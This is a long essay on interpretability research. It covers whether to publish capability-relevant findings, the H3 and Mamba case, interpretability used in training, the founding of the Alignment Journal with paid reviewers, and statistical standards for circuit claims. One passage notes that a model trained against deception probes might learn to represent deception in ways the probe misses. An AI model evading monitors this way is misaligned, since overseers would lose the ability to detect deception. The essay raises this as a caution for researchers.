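In a 2023 forum post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case whether to publish. They thought publishing was worthwhile as long as it didn't advance capabilities more than safety. Making AI safe will probably take many people, and newcomers can't build on documents they never see. Publication also gives researchers and their organisations legitimacy, attracts people from outside the field, and encourages authors to make their results robust because others will examine them.

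A researcher should weigh these benefits against how much the work could advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways this could happen. An interpretability result might directly show how to improve a model. It might give someone else an idea for an improvement. Or it might lead to a tool that speeds up ordinary development, for instance by showing engineers whether a model has learned a concept so they can adjust its training sooner.

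They thought the risk was highest for fundamental insights into how networks work, lower for detection methods such as probes, and very low for a paper that describes one more circuit. They also warned that a few results probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so someone who has published five minor findings without incident has learned little about whether a major one is safe to release.

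The researcher can then choose how widely to share the work. Hobbhahn and Chan listed four options, from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document sent to a few trusted people, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a preprint on arXiv, and a conference paper. They placed the forums second because a large share of forum readers cared about safety. Only the private document offers much protection, though, because anyone can read a forum post, and they acknowledged that a popular one can spread widely. They advised researchers to be cautious by default because nobody can reliably take back a result after sharing it.

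Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, proposed a more restrictive approach the same year. Interpretability researchers from different organisations would form a network, share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the most capable systems.

Soares did not want the whole field to go private immediately. He guessed that it was still far from any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements first, and would need to become private before then. He also thought it much more important to stop publishing research that aims directly at capabilities.

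His network would be difficult to set up. When another supporter of secrecy recommended sharing work only within a "local cluster", a forum reader asked how that could be done outside a single organisation. The supporter had no better suggestion than a single research group, but thought a private version of arXiv and legal agreements might help. No such network appears to have been created.

Neel Nanda opposed most secrecy. He thought researchers should worry more about which projects they choose, because work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. He was particularly concerned about beginners, who sometimes worry so much that they don't get started, even though their first projects are very unlikely to produce a dangerous advance. Casper agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

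Another objection to secrecy is that it suits some kinds of research better than others. A small group can keep one big theoretical insight private without losing much. But if interpretability improves mainly through software tools that thousands of people use, complain about and fix, keeping the tools private would prevent most of the improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a team discovers how language models store certain information. It can keep the discovery to itself, share it with a trusted network, or publish it. All the numbers here are invented, and the value of keeping it within the team is set at zero. The value of sharing it more widely is

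V = aS − b(1 − q)C + eE.

S is the gain in safety if everyone can use the result, and C is the harm if people use it to build more powerful systems. q is the probability that those people would soon find the result anyway, so publication is responsible for only a fraction (1 − q) of the harm. E is the benefit of outside error-checking. If the result has a 20% chance of being wrong, and relying on a wrong result would do 10 units of harm, then full outside checking is worth up to 2 units.

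Publication produces these effects in full, so a, b and e are 1. The network is assumed to provide 40% of the safety gain (a = 0.4) and 25% of the error-checking (e = 0.25), and to have a 10% chance of a leak (b = 0.1).

With S = 10, C = 20, q = 60% and E = 2, publication is worth 10 − 8 + 2 = 4 and the network is worth 4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.7. The team should publish, though the difference is only 0.3.

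| Assumption | Publish | Trusted network | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4.0 | 3.7 | Publish |
| Chance of rediscovery is 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 | Network |
| Nobody counts the value of error-checking | 2.0 | 3.2 | Network |
| Network delivers 60% of the safety gain | 4.0 | 5.7 | Network |
| Capability harm is 10 instead of 20 | 8.0 | 4.1 | Publish |

Publishing stops being the best option when the chance of rediscovery falls below about 58%, and below 40% it is worse than telling nobody. A researcher could easily be wrong about this chance by 20 percentage points, because the people most likely to make the same discovery may work at companies that keep their research secret.

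The example also assumes that whoever rediscovers the result would use it without publishing it. If they published it, the safety gain, like the capabilities gain, would happen even if the original team withheld the result. A high chance of rediscovery would then make the team's decision less important instead of favouring publication.

Much of the disagreement between Nanda and the supporters of secrecy is about what share of the safety gain a small network could deliver. Nanda expects the most important progress to come from a large field that includes academics. Someone who thinks a few dozen committed researchers could do most of the useful work will reach a different conclusion, even with the same estimate of the danger.

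### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-known test of these premises is the H3 architecture. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) introduced it to solve a problem with state space models, an alternative to transformers.

In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a running summary, or state, of fixed size. When it reads input u_i, it updates its state x and produces an output y:

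x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. Computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, so long texts take much less work to process. But these models were worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues drew on work by Anthropic researchers, who had argued that components called induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input. They tested small models on two artificial tasks based on that ability. In the induction head task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it read pairs of letters and numbers, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", and then had to give the number paired with a given letter, such as 2 for "a".

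Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues built a layer with the missing abilities. It contains two state space models joined by multiplications. The first has a short memory of recent tokens. When the layer reads "2", this memory shows that the previous token was "a", and a multiplication lets the "2" through to the second model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the stored "2". Like the short memory, the early head in the induction circuit records which token came before.

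| Test | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head task (% correct; chance is 5%) | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Associative recall (% correct; chance is 25%) | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces are the older state space designs. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models in the last row had about 125 million parameters. H3 closed most of the gap between the older designs and the transformer.

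H3 is a clear case of interpretability research giving capability researchers an idea, the second of Hobbhahn and Chan's three routes. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that the induction head work was a core motivation. Concern about H3 on Twitter helped prompt their post.

The induction head paper's influence is less clear. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits it with introducing the associative recall task, but Fu and colleagues cite an earlier source. They also drew on linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less compute and already used multiplications. Anthropic's paper probably helped mainly by giving a reason to think that these abilities mattered for language.

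Some of H3's most impressive results also depended little on the new layer. When Fu and colleagues kept two ordinary attention layers and used H3 for the rest, perplexity fell to 19.6, lower than the transformer's. But a hybrid of attention and the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8. Most of the advantage over the transformer therefore came from combining attention with a state space model, which didn't require the insight about induction heads.

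### Whether the advance lasted

In a forum discussion later in 2023, Chan gave the standard reply to the H3 example, which is that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models or survived as models grew larger. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", an argument by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human insight. Chan did not conclude that everything should be published, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

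According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, H3 gave way within about a year to designs that process each token differently depending on its content. The most influential was Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), in which several parameters depend on the current token, so the model can retain some information and ignore the rest. Dao had also co-written the H3 paper.

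Mamba, which simplified and adapted H3's design, also had a link to interpretability. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from artificial tasks, including the induction head task, which their model could still solve on sequences of more than a million tokens.

By 2026, much larger models used state space layers and similar components. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 public models from four families that combine such layers with attention. The largest has 397 billion parameters. In the Qwen3.5 family, three linear attention layers precede each full attention layer. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) mentions recent uses of linear attention in "frontier models", always combined with some form of ordinary attention.

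NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an even larger hybrid, with 550 billion parameters and a later version of Mamba. NVIDIA reports that it is about as accurate as other leading open models and produces text up to 5.9 times as fast. Part of the speed difference may come from the software, because NVIDIA tested its model with different software from the others. A faster model is more capable for many purposes, because a user can run it for longer or run more copies for the same money.

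The claim that this line of work disappeared when models grew is therefore no longer safe. But much of the work would probably exist without interpretability, because linear attention dates from 2020 and several of the hybrids use methods that descend from it rather than from H3. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the strongest closed models use anything similar.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) disputes the Bitter Lesson argument more directly. Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped develop causal abstraction, says that improvements based on interpretability need not be complicated or depend on human knowledge of a subject. His example is how transformers track word order. Researchers studied the limits of an early method and replaced it with one that made much longer inputs possible, which more computing power alone would not have done.

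This uses a broad definition of interpretability, since many of the researchers involved would have said they were simply studying transformers. Potts's list of other successes is similarly broad, and includes a 2013 method for improving an image classifier, extra tokens that improved vision transformers, and H3.

Potts mentions these cases to defend the field against people who think it is useless, and he wants more such cases. But he also believes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. If he is right about both, there is some reason to fear that publication has so far helped capabilities more than safety, although Potts does not draw that conclusion.

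### Interpretability in training

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had made it more capable. By 2026, at least one company was developing methods that use interpretability to train better models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal features to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as facts. A probe identifies claims in the model's answer that may be false, and a reward calculated from the model's features trains it to correct claims it is uncertain about.

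The work came from Goodfire, which calls its broader approach "intentional design". Goodfire says it aims to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. In April 2026, it also published a method that uses probes to trace undesirable behaviour back to the data that caused it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to describe the data in the later stages of training and to shape what the model learns from it.

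These methods are hard to classify as either safety or capability research. A model that makes fewer false claims is both safer to rely on and a better product. Goodfire offers its customers a platform for designing and monitoring models, so it has a commercial reason to make interpretability useful in training. In 2023, Nanda predicted that using interpretability to steer models would easily improve both safety and capabilities, but he thought researchers should try it anyway to find out whether it worked.

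Training with interpretability tools may also make the tools less reliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model might stop deceiving people, or it might learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Goodfire similarly warns that if the data push a model to learn a concept and developers block the direction that represents it, the model will eventually represent it another way.

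Hobbhahn and Chan raised a separate reason for caution. They compared publishing every detection method to leaking exam questions, and suggested keeping some tests in reserve. This could justify withholding a detector even if it does nothing to advance capabilities, but outsiders would then be unable to check whether it worked.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies also withhold research to protect their profits, and outsiders may struggle to tell which motive is responsible. A company worried about speeding up AI capabilities should avoid using a dangerous insight in its own products, while one worried about competitors would use it and keep it secret. The two motives should also lead to different decisions about embarrassing results, because publishing evidence that a safety method fails poses little risk to the world but may harm the company's reputation.

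The known restrictions look mainly commercial. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that, to protect its competitive position, Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company had begun to limit publication around 2022.

Other companies have given safety as a reason for withholding research. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share safety research. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, though this policy also protects its commercial advantage.

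None of the three companies appears to have published a rule specifically about when an interpretability result is too useful to release. They still publish interpretability research, such as DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's study of Claude's internal workspace, but outsiders don't know what, if anything, they have held back.

Safety research is hard to separate from commercial research at Anthropic. In a 2023 discussion, one forum participant suspected that its interpretability team felt pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve its models. Others thought the team probably had almost complete freedom. Neither side offered much evidence. Casper's partial solution for risky research in general was to give it to people who would not profit from the results.

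### Who decides, and who finds the errors

Under Hobbhahn and Chan's framework, the researchers decide for themselves and ask someone more senior if they are unsure. This is quick and requires no new institution, but it works badly when several teams have the same result, because the most optimistic team effectively decides for everyone. Suppose five teams independently make a discovery that they ought to keep private, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

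Soares's network would help those teams to coordinate if they all belonged to it. He left researchers to decide what to keep private, and his proposal does not explain who would admit members or deal with someone who broke the promise. An employee's promise also would not bind an AI company, so Anthropic could use a finding to improve Claude even if one of its interpretability researchers had promised not to.

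At a company, the staff who clear papers for release make the final decision on whether to publish a result, and outsiders usually do not know that a decision was made.

All these arrangements make errors harder to find. In the dispute over permutation networks, which Lan and colleagues use as an example, later teams could correct the first explanation because the first team had published it. If that team had shared it only with a trusted network, someone in that group would have needed the time and interest to retrain the models and correct it. Members who admire one another's work and share assumptions may not look very hard for errors.

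One participant in the forum debates suggested publishing only the parts of a study that bear on safety. Readers would then have a conclusion without some of the experiments they need to test it. A better option for a withheld study would be to give the complete code, data and failed experiments to a few people outside the team, including someone sceptical of the result, and pay them to repeat the study. This would somewhat increase the risk of a leak.

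A lab that withholds a result could also set a date to reconsider. Others become more likely to rediscover the result over time, so the benefit of secrecy usually shrinks, while the harm from an undetected error can grow as more people rely on the result. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo may therefore hinder error correction less than an indefinite promise of secrecy made for better reasons.

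## A peer-reviewed journal for alignment research

Researchers who decide to publish still need someone to read their work closely, and neither the forums nor the overloaded conferences can guarantee that. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits thread, relied on volunteer editors to do this until they stopped in 2021. In 2026 another group founded the Alignment Journal for research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and they plan to pay its reviewers.

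### What Distill cost its editors

Distill published unusually clear explanations of ideas in machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. Both new research and better explanations of known results could qualify for publication. Reviewers used a worksheet to score each article from 1 to 5 on its writing, its diagrams, how well the evidence supported the claims, how critically the authors assessed their own limitations, and how easily someone else could replicate or falsify the results.

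Each Distill article was a web page whose text and code were stored in a GitHub repository. An editor took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers raised problems in the repository's issue tracker, and Distill made the whole exchange public when it published the article. Readers could then raise further problems there. Some articles had notebooks, pages of code that ran in a browser, so a reader could try a new experiment within minutes. About 3% of the people who viewed those articles opened a notebook.

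Distill warned authors to expect 100 hours or more of work. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) recalls deleting everything and starting again a couple of times while working on an article with Olah and other editors. The editors had full-time research jobs, and mentoring authors on a single article could take them 20 to 80 hours. Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018 (Distill, 2018).

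Mentoring also put editors in an awkward position, because they had to accept or reject articles they had spent weeks improving. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have disqualified the editor as a judge. In 2018 the editors dropped the promise of mentoring and began appointing outsiders as acting editors when they had a conflict of interest. They still had too much to do, and in July 2021 they announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite.

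Burnout was only part of the reason. According to Distill (2021), the editors had expected that publishing interactive articles in a journal would earn them academic credit. They came to think that open-minded institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones wouldn't value it even in a journal. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. They also noticed that reviewers worked far harder on papers that seemed important to the field than on routine ones.

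A successor therefore needs a lasting supply of expert labour, and must offer authors something they can't get by posting their papers online.

### From submission to publication

Jess Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national IT laboratory, are the managing editors of the Alignment Journal. In April 2026, they and their colleagues set out tentative plans for the journal in *An Alignment Journal*, and the new editorial board can change them.

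An author first posts the paper under their own name on a public preprint server such as arXiv, unless the server doesn't accept that kind of paper. The author then submits a PDF to the journal. An editor checks it and may decline it without review. If the paper passes, the journal lists it on its homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review it. Outsiders will therefore be able to tell if a listed paper is never published in the journal.

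A senior editor usually passes the paper to an action editor, who does much the same job as an area chair at a conference. The action editor picks the reviewers. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors typically invite at most one of those suggested.

Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves. Reports are due in four weeks. A reviewer can ask questions before writing a report, so that a simple misunderstanding doesn't waste days of work. The discussion that follows should resemble a private forum thread, and the editor closes it once it stops being useful.

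The Alignment Journal expects to pay about $500 to $2,000 for each review, or an average of about $3,000 for each paper. Under the sample schedule, a reviewer would earn, in dollars,

m(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a.

Here p is the number of pages excluding appendices, and w is how many weeks early the report is. The multiplier m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and a is 1 for the reviewer who writes the published summary and 0 for the others. A reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary report on a 20-page paper, delivered one week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early if they also wrote the summary.

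To be accepted, a paper must be correct, add to a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". The full board of senior editors handles appeals. An adviser can also serve as ombudsman for complaints about the editors.

Once a paper is accepted, one of its reviewers writes a summary, or "reviewer abstract", which is one to three paragraphs long and appears beside the authors' own abstract. The reviewer describes what the paper adds to earlier work, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. If the authors have not shared the code or data needed to repeat the work, the reviewer should say so. The authors need not agree with the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't settle on the wording.

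The journal charges no fees and by default names the reviewers of accepted papers. When it rejects a paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, and the authors may publish the discussion if they think it was unfair. Riedel hopes the journal will eventually publish papers about a month after submission, which would require reviewers to finish well before their four-week deadline.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some support, and NTT Research contributes in kind. The journal's legal home is Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of the PIBBSS research fellowship, though the organisers expect to form an independent non-profit. Riedel thinks that accepting money from AI companies would not be worth the added risk of bias.

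By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal had appointed eight senior editors and seven advisers and was inviting submissions from researchers whose papers had been selected. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It had not yet announced a published paper, so it could not be judged by its results.

### Little room for circuits

The journal's scope includes interpretability but excludes most mechanistic interpretability papers. The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They say they will usually decline several kinds of paper without review, including interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such a finding can establish.

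The original paper on the indirect object circuit would probably fail that test, since it describes how one model does one task. The argument over subspace patching would have a better chance, because it concerns what researchers can prove about any model by using a method. The guarantees of minimum accuracy that Wu and colleagues calculated for permutation networks would also have a better chance.

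John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson give an example of theoretical interpretability in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference where the journal's organisers first tried paying reviewers. Dunbar and Aaronson studied when a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. They proved that this depends on the activation function, which must be non-linear and average zero when its input follows a bell curve. ReLU fails because it is never negative and averages about 0.4. They then conjectured, roughly, that any very unlikely property of such a network must have a concise explanation in the network's structure. They argued that if the conjecture is true, a complete explanation of a network ought to account for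 any such property, which gives mechanistic interpretability a concrete goal.

The organisers also want more negative results, including refutations of published work, which should help people who find a flaw in a popular method. But when a reader asked about replications, the organisers said they had no plans yet to accept them, so someone who repeated a circuit study and confirmed it would have to publish elsewhere.

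### Paying reviewers

Payment should make it easier to recruit busy people, and the sample schedule rewards quality more than speed. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer earns an extra $500 for an excellent review and at most $400 for speed.

The money may not go to the checks that mechanistic interpretability needs most. A reviewer might spend several days rerunning a paper's activation patching code. The payment schedule pays by the page, excludes appendices and has no separate fee for running code, so the only extra pay for this work would be the doubling for excellence. A fixed payment for repeating one central experiment would do more to catch the errors that a careful reader can't see.

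The organisers worry that payment could crowd out the sense of duty that leads people to review without pay. They cite a well-known case from Israel, where parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them for lateness. Because editors decide which reviews are excellent, reviewers might also suspect them of paying their friends more, or of paying more for a favourable report.

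ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for writing the abstract, at a total cost of about $850 a paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. Since the conference also set deadlines, the organisers couldn't tell whether the money had made a difference. When they described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet sent the payments or surveyed the reviewers.

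Some reviewers, including many government employees and some foreign students, can't accept payment. The journal offers to donate their fee to a charity instead, but admits this is a much weaker incentive.

Paying for close reading also limits how many papers the journal can handle. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing the 801 submissions to the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would have cost about $2.4 million. Editors will therefore have to reject most weak papers themselves. They will also have to find reviewers, moderate discussions, grade reports and negotiate the wording of abstracts. The plan is to pay reviewers but not editors, and this looks like its weakest part because Distill's volunteers burned out doing editorial work.

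The organisers have at least avoided some of Distill's workload. They don't promise to mentor authors, and they don't plan to support interactive diagrams, which they think would take too much effort for a modest benefit. Authors who want such diagrams will still need their own website.

### Named reviewers and frank criticism

A junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a senior one who could later be on a hiring committee. Anonymity during the review helps only a little if the journal publishes the reviewer's name at the end. Publishing names should make reviewers careful about recommending a paper that could turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't hold them accountable for helping to get a good paper rejected. The organisers acknowledge that this could let someone block a paper unfairly.

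The *Reviewer guidelines* of JoVI, a journal of visualization research, encourage reviewers to sign their reviews but don't require it. Only the action editor has to be named. The Alignment Journal, by contrast, will grant reviewers permanent anonymity in unusual cases. JoVI's rule is probably better for a small field, where people are more likely to need a favour from someone they have reviewed.

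The examples from ODYSSEY are mildly encouraging. Two of the three reviewer abstracts the organisers reproduced were signed, and both contained real criticism. Rif Saurous wrote that a paper on how general abilities emerge in models didn't explain why many general-purpose circuits should suddenly appear above a certain model size. Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions. But the organisers chose these examples, and all three papers had been accepted.

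Because authors can withdraw, a dispute could undo weeks of everyone's work, which gives reviewers another reason to soften the abstract. The organisers had feared such disputes at ODYSSEY but saw very few, which may have been because reviewers avoided saying anything that might cause one.

eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, has removed the accept-or-reject decision that follows review. eLife's *Review Process* explains that editors choose which preprints to review, and the journal then publishes every one of them. As described in eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, each comes with an assessment, the public reviews and any response from the authors. Readers can therefore see what experts thought of the weak papers as well as the good ones. With the Alignment Journal, they will usually see criticism only of papers that the reviewers thought good enough to publish.

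### Independent experts and academic recognition

In a small field, the people who understand a paper best have often worked with its authors, which gives them a conflict of interest. Distill's editors faced such conflicts so often that they changed their procedure instead of asking their steering committee to find a substitute each time. The Alignment Journal hopes to solve the problem partly by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

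Ordinary software for finding reviewers won't help much with that. The Alignment Journal points out that even tools designed to compare the meaning of papers learn largely from citations which topics are related. If two groups study the same thing but never cite each other, the software may not connect them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers and the NLP researchers they overlooked were in roughly this position. The organisers are trying language models instead, which might recognise the same idea under two names. An editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

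Public listings should also help. SciPost Physics already invites any researcher to report on a paper under review. Volunteers may be the authors' friends or rivals, so an editor still has to check each one. A mathematician or neuroscientist from outside the field will be more independent but may not notice that, for example, a sparse autoencoder study has no random-network baseline. The safest choice would be one reviewer from inside the field and one from outside.

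It will be hard to persuade universities that a paper in the journal counts. The organisers plan to provide permanent identifiers and a registered journal number, but Distill had those too. Distill asked institutions to accept an unfamiliar format, whereas the new journal has the advantage of publishing conventional papers. Its editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and one of its advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026.

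Even so, a PhD student who chose this journal over ICML would be taking a risk, because the journal doesn't allow authors to publish the same work elsewhere. The student could present a shorter version at a conference first and then send the journal a substantially extended one. That seems the most likely way for the journal to attract good papers before it has a reputation.

The journal's emphasis on insight and value could help its reputation more than its reliability. Responsible Journals' *At what stage of the publication process does review take place?* cites Horbach and Halffman's finding that journals that select papers for novelty or expected impact retract more of them. This may be partly because more people examine important papers. The guide also cites evidence that reviewers comment more on a study's theory and framing than on whether its evidence is sound, so there is reason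 to give them explicit instructions about experiments.

### What automated checks can do

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely but holds them responsible for the result. The organisers think a ban would be impossible to enforce. Their first tool is meant to help editors screen submissions by looking for errors that an expert can confirm from a paragraph or two, such as a mistake in a proof. They may also buy a detailed machine-written report on each paper for about $30. Under the journal's plan, reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer what they look for.

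The best evidence on AI-written reviews comes from the AAAI conference, which gave every paper an official AI review in its 2026 cycle. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. However, the AI reviews also contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. About 47% of reviewers said that the AI had caught something people would have struggled to notice, and about 49% said that it had missed something people would have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

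AAAI's researchers also had a language model plant errors in 120 accepted papers to make 783 altered versions. Their system examines a paper in several stages, and its detection rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt's. All the errors were in the text of the papers, so the test didn't cover bugs in researchers' code.

Respondents to the survey most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. Two of the Alignment Journal's three criteria depend on that kind of judgement, so people will still have to make most of the decisions. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has found that the best models' overall ratings agree with human ratings about as well as human ratings agree with one another. But it compared only 33 to 45 pairs, and because experts often disagree, matching their level of agreement is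 not a demanding standard.

Software may be more useful for improving human reviews. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers private feedback from a language model. Judges preferred the revised reviews to the originals 89% of the time, without knowing which was which. The Alignment Journal may try something similar, and expects few enough papers at first that an editor could check the feedback before a reviewer sees it.

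*Mirror*, a fully automated journal of AI interpretability, goes much further. It publishes research that language models have carried out and written up, much of it mechanistic. The Alignment Journal's organisers asked their readers whether anyone found *Mirror* valuable. Its value would be difficult to judge unless people repeated the experiments.

### Existing alternatives

Most mechanistic interpretability papers that the Alignment Journal declines would suit *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). TMLR accepts submissions all year and judges them mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. A careful study of one circuit can meet these criteria without a general theorem. TMLR has also published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a kind of paper that the Alignment Journal will consider only if it has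 enough original synthesis. Machine learning departments already know TMLR, so an author gives up less by choosing it. The Alignment Journal adds payment, a summary written for readers, and editors who know why a result might matter for alignment.

Neither journal can review a paper unless its authors submit it, and companies have little need to submit theirs. An outside evaluator can assess work without waiting for a submission. The Unjournal publishes evaluations and ratings but doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can still publish their work wherever they like. It has mostly covered economics and policy, including research on the governance and risks of AI. In principle, it could commission experts to assess an article on Anthropic's website, although they would have no more access to Claude's weights than other outsiders.

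Speed is also a serious problem for this approach. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published a forum essay that used charts with hidden axis values to estimate how inefficient one method of training AI models is. Six months later, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reported that nobody had independently checked his calculations. By then, several newer studies had changed the evidence, and the organisers were asking whether an evaluation was still worth doing and whether they should move into technical safety research at all, given that the Alignment Journal was about to start.

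## Continuous review and shared standards of evidence

A journal can pay people to read papers closely, but reviewers also need to know what evidence to ask for. In 2023, Stephen Casper complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers were accepting claims on too little evidence. Other researchers have since proposed statistical tests, a common benchmark, and a public platform where review would continue after publication.

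### Casper's complaints

Casper objected first to the way researchers selected their examples. A 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues had popularised feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The images on the article's cover are easy to describe, but Casper found the images for random neurons in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection, much less clear. Casper also questioned one of the article's chosen examples, a neuron described as responding to cats, foxes and cars, because he thought the cars looked more like pool tables.

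Circuits have the same problem, because a large network has so many neurons and connections that anyone who searches through them will find some that seem to fit together. Casper thought an early article in the Circuits thread had done this with neurons that detect curves. He called its explanation a great hypothesis, but the article did not account for how many other groups of neurons the researchers could have picked.

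Casper also criticised most of the papers for studying small tasks, such as adding numbers or completing a sentence with the right name, without explaining the choice. Readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had tried several tasks and reported the one that worked. Small tasks also make the work too easy, because a person can guess the algorithm in advance. He expected dangerous failures in advanced AI to have much less obvious causes.

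Finally, Casper thought researchers relied too much on whether an explanation seemed right. In one Anthropic study, researchers called a network more interpretable on the evidence that people found it easier to think of explanations for its neurons, but an explanation that comes easily can still be wrong. He was also unimpressed when researchers found a circuit that could do a task by itself. Ramanujan and colleagues had produced working networks in 2020 just by deleting the connections that didn't help, so a researcher who searches hard enough for a working circuit may be creating a mechanism instead of discovering one.

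Some of the work Casper criticised had passed peer review at ICLR, including the indirect object paper and a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network that does modular addition. Casper praised the tests in the first and thought the second left little doubt about how its network worked, but he objected that neither gave engineers anything they could use. Reviewers are unlikely to reject a careful paper for studying a toy task when most of the field does the same.

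### What each check would catch

Most of the standards researchers have proposed are familiar from statistics or other parts of machine learning. Lan and colleagues include versions of all of them in their advice for auditors.

| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Show random examples | A neuron seems to detect cats because the researcher left out the cars |
| Run the method on a null baseline | The method finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing |
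| Intervene on the model | A probe reads information that the model stores but never uses |
| Test on held-out data | A circuit fits only the prompts on which the researchers found it |
| Report negative cases | A good average hides inputs on which the explanation fails |
| Use a common benchmark | A method looks good because its inventors chose the task, the model and the score |

A result that passes one check still needs the others. The misleading directions in the subspace patching dispute passed a causal test. Explanations of sparse autoencoder latents passed a kind of held-out test by predicting activity in new passages, but explanations for random networks often did about as well.

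### How luck produces circuits

Suppose a researcher tests 200 candidate circuits, of which ten carry out the behaviour. The test passes a real circuit 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. On average, eight real circuits pass (10 × 0.8), along with 9.5 useless ones (190 × 0.05). More than half of the apparent discoveries are false, and readers who see only the best-looking one cannot know this.

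If none of the 200 circuits were real, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, assuming the tests are independent. Two hundred is a realistic number of candidates, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone make 10,296 possible pairs. A test with a 5% error rate would pass about 515 of those pairs even if none of them did anything interesting.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each circuit would need a p-value of at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This limits the chance of any false positives to at most 5%, but the stricter test will miss more real circuits. Alternatively, the researcher can retest the circuits that passed on new data. On average, 6.4 of the eight real circuits would pass again, along with about 0.5 useless ones. The share of false discoveries would fall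 from 54% to 7%.

To apply the correction, the researcher has to count every candidate, including those left out of the paper. Both remedies protect only against circuits that pass by chance. If a useless circuit passes because the test is flawed, it will probably pass again on new data.

### Comparing results with random networks

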